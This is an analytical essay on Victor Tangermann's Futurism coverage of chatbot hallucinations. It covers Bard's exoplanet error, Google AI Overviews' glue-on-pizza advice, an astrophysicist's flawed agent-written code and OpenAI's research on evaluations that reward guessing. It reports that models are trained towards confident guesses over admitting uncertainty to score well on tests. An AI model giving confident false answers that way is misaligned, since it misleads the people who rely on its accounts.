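# Victor Tangermann on chatbot hallucinations and high-profile AI errors

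## Who Victor Tangermann is and what he means by hallucination

Victor Tangermann is a senior editor at Futurism, a New York news site for science and technology, where he has written about AI chatbots' false statements since at least August 2023. According to his author page, he joined in 2017 and moved from design into writing and, increasingly, editing. He usually covers NASA and private space companies, artificial intelligence, and technology and medical policy. Futurism's *About Us* page lists him directly below the executive editor. He was still covering AI in October 2026, when he published *Footage of AI Job Interviewer Going Berserk Is Genuinely Terrifying* (2026), about an automated interviewer whose replies turned hostile after a TikTok user answered it in gibberish.

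### How a chatbot can be fluent and wrong

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a system that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Daniela Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Associated Press in 2023 that the models are "designed to predict the next word", and so will sometimes predict it wrongly (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt…*).

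The longer version goes like this. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every word that could follow (strictly, to every fragment of a word). The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more such rounds. The probability that the model gives to a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

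P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the chance of one word given all the words before it, and none represents whether the passage is true. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the same point when she described a language model to O'Brien as a system for "modeling the likelihood of different strings of word forms".

Bender says that when a chatbot's output is correct, it is correct "by chance", which seems too strong. The astrophysicist Paul Sutter better explains why chatbots are right so often in Nautilus' *AI Made Me Look Foolish. Then I Learned* (2026). People write down more true statements than false ones, so in the text a model learns from, the true statement is usually the better prediction. On this account, correctness is a side effect of the statistics, but it is fairly dependable where many people have written the same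 true thing and less so where few have. Thousands of documents name the capital of France, but perhaps only one gives the title of an obscure chemist's thesis, and a model asked for that title can still produce something that looks like one.

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6 per cent of its academic references when asked about science with a broad, settled consensus, a much lower rate than earlier studies had found. Shao calls this evidence "episodic", and it is a single result on a topic where ChatGPT was likely to do well. Still, it gives some support to the part of Bender's argument that does not depend on chance. She expected that if developers tuned the models to be right more often, the remaining errors would fall in obscure matters, where readers are least likely to notice them.

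A later stage of training makes false answers even harder to notice. A raw next-word predictor is unpleasant to talk to, so developers show people alternative answers and tune the model towards the ones they prefer. Sutter writes that people preferred clear, organised and direct answers. As a result, false answers are written in the same assured prose as true ones. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the products "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). He points out that developers optimise them for speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, none of which is the same as truth. According to Axios, the tools might be hallucinating less than they used to, but the errors that remain are a concern because they are convincing.

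In *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* (2026), Tangermann covered a study of how often people catch chatbot errors. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania gave participants reasoning and knowledge questions and let them consult ChatGPT if they wished. In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted it followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time when the advice was right and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much.

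### The word and its neighbours

In *The AI Industry Has a Huge Problem* (May 2025), Tangermann both defines hallucination and criticizes the word, calling it "a conveniently elegant term the industry uses to denote fabrications" that language models often present as fact.

A hallucination, by the ordinary definition, is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", and Shao's definition adds that the output looks plausible.

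By writing "conveniently", Tangermann implies that the industry gains from a word that sounds better than what it names. He doesn't develop the complaint, but Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* also objects to the term as misleading and potentially damaging. Futurism's own substitutes are hardly more exact, though. The headline of Tangermann's August 2023 article, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, is *It's Impossible for Chatbots to Stop Lying, Experts Say*. The label above the May 2025 headline is "Lie to Me", and a September 2025 article is labeled "Lies Generator". A lie requires an intention to deceive, and in Shao's account the absence of that intention is what separates hallucination from human disinformation. "Fabrications", the word Tangermann uses in his running text, neither softens the errors nor implies an intention to deceive.

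The software developer Simon Willison has endorsed a different complaint, that people now apply "hallucination" to any mistake a model makes, though it originally meant material that a model makes up from nothing. Tangermann's articles show some of this drift. In May 2025 the word means a fabricated claim, but the summary line of *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work* (August 2026) applies it to a flaw in computer code that Sutter had written with an AI's help.

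Retrieval errors are often called hallucinations, but they deserve a separate name. Many chatbots now look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, and a retrieval error is a false or absurd answer that reproduces a bad source. Google has shown AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results since May 2024. In February 2025, one of them cited an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Shao counts this as a hallucination, but a person invented the bees and the system repeated the joke. The distinction matters in practice because even a model with a flawless memory could make this kind of error, and the way to fix it is to choose better sources.

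A model can also abstain by saying that it does not know. In *OpenAI Realizes It Made a Terrible Mistake*, from September 2025, Tangermann summarises the company's argument that tests reward guessing when they give no credit for abstaining.

Newspapers often quote a model's hallucination rate, the share of a test's questions that it answers falsely. The rate depends heavily on the test. In May 2025 a New York Times report, which The Star reprinted as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), gave results for o3, then OpenAI's most powerful reasoning model. (A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers.) o3 hallucinated 33 per cent of the time on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, and 51 per cent of the time on SimpleQA, a set of more general questions. The company Vectara, which asks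 models to summarise news articles and checks for invented details, measured a rate of 6.8 per cent for o3.

The three numbers describe the same model, but they differ because a model summarising a text has the facts in front of it, while a model answering from memory does not, and because some question sets are harder than others. "Hallucinates a third of the time" therefore means little unless the speaker names the test. Tangermann's May 2025 article repeats the 33 per cent figure, and 48 per cent for the smaller o4-mini, as results on OpenAI's "in-house accuracy benchmark". He does not mention that the questions were all about public figures, so a reader could easily mistake the numbers for the share of everyday answers that are false.

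### How the articles are made

Tangermann's articles on the subject are short, and each one starts from someone else's work, usually a news report or a research paper. Two start from personal essays, including *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, which relays the views of Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield.

| Date | Article | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
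| August 2023 | *It's Impossible for Chatbots to Stop Lying, Experts Say* | Associated Press report by O'Brien |
| May 2025 | *The AI Industry Has a Huge Problem* | New York Times report, reprinted in The Star |
| September 2025 | *OpenAI Realizes It Made a Terrible Mistake* | Research paper and blog post by OpenAI |
| September 2025 | *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* | Essay by Wei Xing in The Conversation |
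| March 2026 | *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* | Paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave |
| August 2026 | *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work* | Essay by Paul Sutter in Nautilus |

Tangermann's byline appears on all six. The byline is worth checking each time because Futurism's writers share a house style and several of them cover the same subjects. Futurism's *Hallucinations* tag page credits Noor Al-Sibai with the story about false claims that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok spread after the shooting of Charlie Kirk. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Admits That Its New Model Still Hallucinates*, about the error rate of the model GPT-4.5, could pass for one of Tangermann's stories in tone and subject.

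Tangermann's articles hardly vary in structure. He opens with a paragraph or two in his own voice on why the problem is serious, then names the outside report and works through its findings and best quotations. He closes on the stakes, often the sums that AI companies are spending. Futurism's *Editorial Standards* list this kind of work, which they call "news contextualizing", beside original reporting as part of the site's core product. They require writers to verify the reporting they cite, or to qualify it where they cannot.

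In the body of an article, Tangermann attributes claims to their sources. He reports, for example, that Amr Awadallah, Vectara's chief executive, told the Times that models "will always hallucinate". The opening and the close mostly lack such attributions, and the judgements there are Tangermann's own. His May 2025 article ends by saying that hallucinations "have never been more widespread". No expert in the article makes that claim, and the figures in the Times report do not establish it. Vectara's first estimates, from late 2023, ranged from 3 per cent to 27 per cent depending on the chatbot. The rates that alarmed people in 2025, 6.8 per cent for o3 and 14.3 per cent for the Chinese model R1, fall inside that range, though they were a setback from the 1 or 2 per cent that OpenAI and Google had reached in between. Tangermann may have meant that more people were using chatbots and so seeing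 more false answers in total, which is likely, but he gives no count.

Tangermann sometimes uses "in other words" to introduce a plain restatement, but in his September 2025 article on OpenAI he uses it to introduce a stronger claim. He reports that some experts think hallucinations are intrinsic to the technology, and then writes that, in other words, language models "may be a dead end" in the search for AI with a reliable grasp of facts. This inference is contestable, since a model that can never reach zero errors might still make few enough to be useful. Later in the article, he uses the same phrase to introduce the statement that OpenAI admits to "a grave structural error" in how the industry trains AI. That wording is Tangermann's. In its post, OpenAI claims that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

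Headlines call for the most caution, partly because an editor may have written them. In one headline Xing "finds" what he "argued" in the text, though it was an argument about how customers might react, not a finding. The headline about most people doing what ChatGPT tells them omits that the figure of roughly four in five covers only the occasions when a participant had chosen to consult the chatbot. The August 2023 headline attributed to "experts" the view that truthful chatbots were impossible, but only some of the experts in the Associated Press report held it. Bender told O'Brien that the problem "isn't fixable", but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected it to be in "a much, much better place" within two years, and Shane Orlick, president of the writing-software company Jasper AI, expected steady improvement without perfection. Tangermann's second paragraph is fairer than the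 headline, since he writes that the question "remains up for debate".

Tangermann's May 2025 article makes two important omissions that a reader would notice only by opening the Times report it summarises. The first is OpenAI's reply, in which spokesperson Gaby Raila said that hallucinations are "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models" and that the company was working to reduce them. The second is part of a remark by Pratik Verma, whose company Okahu helps businesses deal with hallucinations. Tangermann quotes him as saying that failing to handle these errors properly "basically eliminates the value of AI systems". In the Times, Verma first complains about the time it takes to sort factual responses from false ones, and he ends the sentence by adding that the systems "are supposed to automate tasks for you". He meant that a tool saves no labour if checking its output takes as long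 as the work it replaced, but the shortened quotation reads as a verdict on the technology as a whole.

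## Three kinds of error: Bard's telescope, glue on pizza and a scientist's code

People use the word "hallucination" for at least three different failures. In a fabrication, the model produces a false statement of its own, as Google's chatbot Bard did about a telescope in an advertisement. In a retrieval error, the model repeats a bad source, as when Google's search summaries recommended glue on pizza. The third failure is faulty work, a flaw in something the model makes for its user, such as a program that runs smoothly but gives wrong results. A colleague of the astrophysicist Paul Sutter spotted such a flaw during Sutter's talk.

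### Bard and the first picture of an exoplanet

Google announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023, some weeks before the public could use it. Olson (2023) reported in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* that Google ran a Twitter advertisement that week describing Bard as "a launchpad for curiosity". In it, a user asked which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about, and Bard gave three answers. According to Howell (2023), in *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion*, the two about "green pea" galaxies and galaxies 13 billion years old were correct. The third was that Webb took the "very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system".

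Astronomers took such a picture in 2004, when they photographed the planet 2M1207b with the Very Large Telescope, a European observatory in Chile. Webb did not launch until December 2021.

Bard's answer would have been correct if it had said "its very first pictures" instead of "the very first pictures", but nobody, especially a nine-year-old, would read the original that way. Payload's *BardAI Incorrectly Answers JWST Question* attributes the error to phrasing, because Webb had photographed a planet named HIP 65426 b in 2022. Payload adds that nobody had imaged that planet before, but Howell's narrower claim that it was the first exoplanet Webb imaged directly is safer.

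Bard seems to have garbled a real fact, so its famous error may not be a hallucination in the word's original sense of something made up from nothing.

The mistake came to light hours before Google held a launch event for Bard in Paris, Coulter reported for Reuters. By midday on Wednesday 8 February, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, had fallen from $108 to about $99, according to Bove (2023) in *A robot's $100 billion error*. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

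That figure is still associated with the error, but the error may not account for all of it. Microsoft had announced a version of Bing with ChatGPT's abilities the day before, so investors had another reason to worry about Google. Slashdot's *After Google's AI Chatbot Made a Mistake, Its Shares Dropped* (2023) notes that Microsoft's shares rose 3 per cent while Alphabet's fell, and that Alphabet's kept falling until Friday, for a three-day drop of around 11.5 per cent. By then the telescope error had been public for two days. KSL's *How much money did Google lose after new Bard AI chatbot error?* is more careful than most headlines, saying the mistake "likely played a role" in a two-day fall of $160 billion. The two explanations overlap, because a botched demonstration is itself a reason to think a company has fallen behind.

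A Google spokesperson told Bove that the error showed the importance of "a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week with outside testers. But Google had picked this answer for an advertisement and could have checked it with one search. Tangermann has no known article on the Bard advertisement.

### How a joke became a recipe

Frank Landymore's Futurism article *The Reason That Google’s AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza* starts from a screenshot that someone posted in May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States. The user had searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza", and the AI summary suggested, among other things, adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to the sauce.

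The advice came from a Reddit thread titled "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily". A user had posted it eleven years earlier, almost certainly as a joke, and 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traces the summary's wording directly to that comment, which had eight upvotes. Landymore considered the thread's top reply, "Too much sauce, bro", the real answer.

Landymore blames developers for training models on as much of the internet as they can. Google had signed a $60 million deal with Reddit that February to train its AI on users' posts. But the system did not need to have learned the joke in training. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s AI Overviews gets things wrong*, Chirag Shah of the University of Washington gives a likelier explanation, that the software used retrieval-augmented generation to look up the thread before answering. The thread was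 about the same problem as the query, so it probably appeared relevant. The model then summarized it without checking whether the advice was sound. Google would not confirm that it used this method, but its public explanation that month, *AI Overviews*, fits Shah's account. In it, Google blamed "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". If Shah is right, deleting every joke from the training data would not have helped while the thread stayed in the search index.

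Google described two other causes. One is a "data void", a question about which the web has little serious material. The advice to eat a small rock every day came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The other is misreading a source. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked how many Muslim presidents the United States had had, and the overview answered one, Barack Obama. It cited a chapter in an academic book whose title is a question about whether Obama was America's first Muslim president. Mitchell says the system took the essay to mean the opposite of its argument. This is a fabrication even though the system had looked something up, because the model introduced the falsehood while using a sound source.

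Whether "hallucination" should also cover the glue advice depends partly on whether one takes the user's view or the engineer's. In *36 posts tagged "hallucinations"*, Willison describes a December 2024 summary that gave the plot and release date of *Encanto 2*, a Disney sequel that exists only on a fan-fiction site. He called it a hallucination, and readers objected that the model had summarised its source as intended. Willison granted that this was not the classic kind, but kept the word for the system as a whole because its statements about the world were untrue. That is reasonable for a user, but an engineer still needs to know whether to repair the search or the model.

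In *Google’s AI Overviews Caught Giving Dangerous “Health” Advice*, Tangermann adopts the user's point of view without discussing the choice. He calls the glue and the rocks "AI hallucinations" that illustrate persistent problems with tools built on language models. Landymore's article, which traces the advice back to the comment, better explains what went wrong.

Google told Landymore that the vast majority of overviews were of high quality, that many of the bad examples came from uncommon queries, and that some were doctored. It told MIT Technology Review that content that was harmful, obscene or otherwise against its policies appeared in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That figure covers only breaches of Google's content policies, so it doesn't measure how many summaries were merely false.

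Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, announced fixes within the month. Google would get better at detecting nonsensical queries, rely less on satire and on user posts that might mislead, and restrict the overviews on some subjects. It also seems to have shown overviews less often. Fortune (2024) cites an estimate by the marketing company BrightEdge that the share of searches with an overview fell from 84 to 15 per cent, though Google disputed the data and said the sample was unrepresentative.

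The repairs did not fix every error. Fortune reported that the glue answer was still appearing in June 2024, now citing a Business Insider article about the fiasco. The Next Web's *Google’s AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) described overviews that presented entries from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror project, as documented fact. The project's website states plainly that it is fiction.

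### How accurate AI Overviews are now

In 2024, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider baked a pizza with glue and ate it. By the end of 2025, she had changed her mind about Google's AI Overviews. In *Google AI Overviews had the last laugh this year* (Notopoulos, 2025), she reluctantly admits that the summaries have improved a lot and that she uses them all the time. This is one person's impression, and people notice absurd errors more easily than plausible ones. Within weeks, Stuff (2026) relayed a Guardian investigation which found that Google had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called the exact opposite of the right advice. Google then switched off the summaries for certain medical questions.

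Measurements partly support Notopoulos. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test the summaries, and the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reprints the Times report. Oumi entered 4,326 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA test into Google's search engine. It found that 85 per cent of the answers were accurate in October 2025 and 91 per cent in February 2026, after Google had moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3.

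Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains the method. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the summary, turned it into text and fetched the passages that it cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the answer with the known one. A second model, built by Oumi, checked whether the cited passages supported every claim in the summary. Oumi could make that second check only where it could find the exact passages, which left 1,609 summaries from February:

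| Result | Share of the 1,609 summaries |
|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 52% |
| Incorrect | 9% |

Answers became more accurate between October and February, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37 to 56 per cent. Webb counts any claim that the cited passage does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true, and by that definition finds that a third of all claims are hallucinations. Webb also concedes that Oumi cannot see what text Google gives the model, so some of these claims may come from pages the summary did not list.

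Google told Ortiz for *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) that the study had "serious holes". It complained that one AI had graded another, that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, and that the test's questions are not what people search for. Webb replies that people checked the AI judges' work, though the sample he describes is only 25 summaries. He also points out that Gemini models score within about 3 per cent of the same result on Google's own corrected version of SimpleQA.

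Neither reply deals with the third complaint, which Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Ortiz was "somewhat valid". OpenAI kept only questions that had made one of its older models hallucinate, so SimpleQA is probably harder than everyday searching. On the other hand, Oumi marked only the answer to the question, not the rest of the summary. SimpleQA also leaves out subjects without a single indisputable answer, so it can't be used to measure some failings. When researchers at the Australian centre ADM+S looked at searches on one conspiracy theory, for example, 12.5 per cent of the overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. About 90 per cent is therefore a fair estimate for hard questions with definite answers, but it is unreliable for other searches.

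The remaining tenth includes different kinds of error. The overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year was 1986. One of its three sources had no date, one was inexact and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both years, so this was largely a retrieval error. The system's answer about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was a fabrication. It linked to a Classical Music Hall of Fame page that listed him, but wrote above the link that there was no record of his induction. People can also cause retrieval errors deliberately. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist, published a blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating championship that didn't exist, and a day later Google ranked him first among journalists in the sport.

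Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, so a small error rate produces a very large number of errors. A year has 8,760 hours, and the sum goes as follows:

5 trillion searches ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 570 million searches an hour

570 million × 10% wrong ≈ 57 million wrong answers an hour

TechSpot printed the 57 million figure, and the Times wrote of "tens of millions". Both figures depend on how many searches bring up an overview. Ortiz points out that not every search does, and 57 million is right only if every one does. If one search in five did, there would be 114 million overviews an hour, and about 11 million of them would be wrong. To reach even 20 million wrong overviews at this error rate, more than a third of all searches would have to show one. The calculation also applies the error rate on SimpleQA to searches for shop opening times and song lyrics. Still, with an overview on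 one search in five and an error rate of only 1 per cent, Google would publish more than a million wrong answers an hour.

### Who answers for a false summary

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two local publishers. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), AI Overviews had associated the publishers with scams and subscription traps. The system had confused them with companies that did have bad reputations, and none of the pages it linked to made the connection. The court's reasoning depends heavily on the claims being fabricated.

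Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts treat an ordinary search engine as an indirect participant in other people's false statements, liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly liable because an overview makes new assertions instead of listing pages. Earlier courts had not required search engines to check everything, reasoning that the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich judges did not think a summary above the links was necessary for using the internet.

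Google argued that users could check the sources. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not generally excuse whoever made it. Oumi's figures further weaken Google's argument, since the linked sources often do not fully support the summary. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, whom Willison quotes, agree with the outcome. They argue that a company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, and that using software should not change that.

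A retrieval error might be a harder case. The court worried that the publishers had nobody else to sue, because no website had made the claims. If an overview had accurately repeated a libel from someone's blog, the publishers could have sued the blogger, although the court's point about Google restating things in its own words could still apply.

The order is an interim injunction and Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management. Vetrugno lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that support the same conclusion on different legal grounds, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Joe Wilkins covered similar harm in Canada for Futurism, where an overview wrongly labelled the musician Ashley MacIsaac a sex criminal.

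### The code that ran

Sutter's mistake arose from work with AI coding agents, not from a false answer to a question. In his Nautilus essay, he describes an update to VIDE, a program he first built more than a decade ago to find voids, the vast empty regions between galaxies. The agents rewrote its core. The new version was ten times faster, could handle surveys a hundred times larger and used a more sophisticated method for dealing with gaps and ragged boundaries in the data. The agents also produced the plots and drafted the commentary.

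Survey edges are difficult to handle in this work. A survey covers only part of the sky, and a program that treats the unobserved region beyond the edge as empty space may report voids that do not exist. In February 2026, ten minutes into Sutter's presentation to his collaborators, one of them asked about the new treatment of the edges. Sutter answered easily, but when the colleague asked again and pointed, Sutter saw that the treatment was wrong, as was every result that depended on it.

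He does not explain what the mistake was, which irritated at least one reader in a Lemmy discussion of the case. He also does not make clear who devised the scheme for the edges, so the agents may have coded a sound idea badly or an unsound one correctly. Sutter allows for the second possibility in general when he warns of flawless output that "traces cleanly back to an idea that was already wrong".

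On either account, "hallucination" is a poor description, and Sutter's essay never uses the word. Programmers do use it for code, but Willison says they usually mean that a model has called a function or used a software library that does not exist. He considers these the least dangerous mistakes that models make in code. A program with a missing part generally fails when someone runs it, whereas Sutter's ran smoothly. The best argument for the word is that the agents' commentary presumably contained false statements about the sky, but those would have come from the calculation the agents were describing. Programmers have long called this kind of error a "bug", and they were writing subtle bugs before they used AI.

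Tangermann retells the story accurately, with long quotations. The looser word, "hallucination", appears in the summary line and in a remark that academics must answer for any hallucinations they publish. He had been more exact the year before in *AI Code Is a Bug-Filled Mess*, where he wrote of "mistakes" when covering a report by the software company CodeRabbit that found AI-generated code far more error-prone than code written by people. The Sutter article, as quoted in the Lemmy thread, ends by reporting that Futurism ran the essay through Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text, which rated 56 per cent of it as apparently machine-written. Tangermann grants that the tool is "far from perfect", and the result has no bearing on what went wrong with the code.

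A reader could have caught Bard's error by checking an encyclopedia, and the glue advice by opening the Reddit thread. Nobody had published the right output for Sutter's new program, so he would have had to test it, and he writes that a couple of hours would have been enough. He still leaves the coding to AI and has not written a line himself since January, but he now tests the code before he puts his name on it.

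## Why chatbots guess, and whether they can be made to stop

Tangermann's articles repeatedly raise the possibility that nobody will ever fix hallucination. In August 2023, in a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he wrote that some experts, "including executives who are marketing these tools", believe chatbots "are doomed to forever cook up falsehoods". The executives in the Associated Press report behind his article said only that some errors would probably remain.

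In O'Brien's report, Emily Bender says hallucination "isn't fixable" and blames a "mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". Sam Altman predicted in New Delhi in June 2023 that hallucination would be much less of a problem within two years, after a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes asked him about hallucinated ingredients. These views conflict less than they seem to, because error rates could fall a long way and still leave the models unfit for the uses Bender had in mind.

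Altman's two years ran out in June 2025, when OpenAI's newest reasoning models were hallucinating more than the one before them. That September OpenAI still called hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models", though it reported significantly fewer in GPT-5. In April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that rates had "decreased substantially since early models". The paper appeared in Nature, and three of the four people who wrote it did the work at OpenAI. Altman seems to have been right about the improvement but optimistic about the date. He also predicted that by then "we won't still talk about these", which was wrong.

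### What a model cannot learn from its text

The Nature paper revises the one Tangermann covered in September 2025. In both, Adam Kalai and his co-authors start with pretraining, the stage in which developers fit a model to a huge body of text. They assume, generously, that every statement in the text is true, and ask whether the resulting "base model" would still produce falsehoods.

Their proof treats the model as a judge. Mix true statements and random falsehoods half and half, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain small probability. If a falsehood clears that bar, the model will sometimes produce it. If a true statement misses the bar, the probability that belonged to it has gone elsewhere, mostly to falsehoods, because there are so many more of them. Mistakes in judging therefore turn into mistakes in writing:

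error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones. It is tiny for a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one. δ is miscalibration, roughly how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the text, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. A model can learn to judge spelling from its patterns, but birthdays have no patterns to learn.

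For such arbitrary facts, OpenAI's researchers derive a more specific bound. A base model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of seeing something new from the share of observations that were one-offs. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species she has seen only once, about a fifth of her next sightings will probably be of species she has never seen. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there once, and people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20 per cent of the birthdays they ask for will be missing from the text. The model still produces a birthday, because it learned from text in which people state them. The errors are therefore mainly about people whose birthdays are missing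 from the text, not those whose birthdays appear once.

The full bound, which holds with at least 99 per cent probability, subtracts a few corrections. For birthdays, with s as the share seen once and N as the number of training examples, it is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20 per cent and there are a billion examples, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, leaving a lower bound of 19 per cent for a well-calibrated model.

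This builds on a theorem by Kalai and Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a title more sweeping than the paper's content. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework defines truth only by the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The later papers instead define errors as plausible falsehoods.

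The bound also fails to explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, the invented academic reference. As Kalai and colleagues concede, scholars mention their publications repeatedly, on web pages, CVs and journal sites, so few titles should appear only once. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Poor representation also explains why DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, answered "2" or "3" when OpenAI's researchers asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Models process text in multi-letter chunks, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got the right answer by spelling the word out.

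This does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot, because the bound holds only while δ is small. A developer can make δ large by training the model to say "I don't know" more often than its training text does. OpenAI's researchers give the deliberately trivial example of a program that answers only questions it can look up in a table or work out with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is nearly useless. The paper cites theoretical work by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and others that found this trade-off for broad classes of languages, where a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

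Tangermann's article on the paper presents the view that hallucinations are intrinsic to the technology, but doesn't mention that OpenAI's post lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception.

### How grading rewards a guess

Developers train base models further before releasing them, partly to remove falsehoods, and compare the resulting models on standard tests. OpenAI's researchers looked at ten influential tests and found that nine give a point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" could score below an answer containing hallucinations.

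Under the usual grading rule, a guess that is right with probability p earns p points on average, and abstaining earns zero. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right only one time in 365, but it still has a higher average score than abstaining. A wrong answer scores zero, the same as a blank, so Tangermann is mistaken when he writes that conventional grading penalises incorrect answers. He correctly explains in his next paragraph that the system rewards guessing.

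The proposed remedy is to print a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and charge t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. Some exams for human students have long done something similar. The average score for answering becomes:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty as 2, but the Nature version has it right.

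| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In its post, OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions that Oumi later used to test Google. The last two rows below apply the penalties to OpenAI's figures.

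| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Even the more careful model would have done better by abstaining every time.

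Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison. Without special instructions, GPT-5-mini was again less accurate than o4-mini, answering 16.0 per cent of questions correctly against 20.6 per cent. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8 per cent against 20.2 per cent. Its earlier deficit came from holding back answers rather than from having less knowledge.

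It is harder to show that grading keeps developers from fixing the problem, and the Nature paper's main experiment does so only partly. The researchers added a simple safeguard to four leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Errors fell in all four, but so did accuracy, from 49 to 36 per cent for Grok and from 37 to 34 for Claude. A company that adopted the safeguard would therefore have dropped on any leaderboard that counts right answers. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and graded by it, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty for errors. The experiment shows that grading by accuracy gives developers a reason to avoid such safeguards, but not that any laboratory has avoided them for that reason.

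Stating the penalty did not by itself stop the guessing. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions, and no model ever abstained. On harder, graduate-level science questions, some models did respond to the penalty. The older GPT-4o raised its abstentions from 5 to 21 per cent when the penalty for a mistake was 100 points. With a penalty that large, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 per cent sure.

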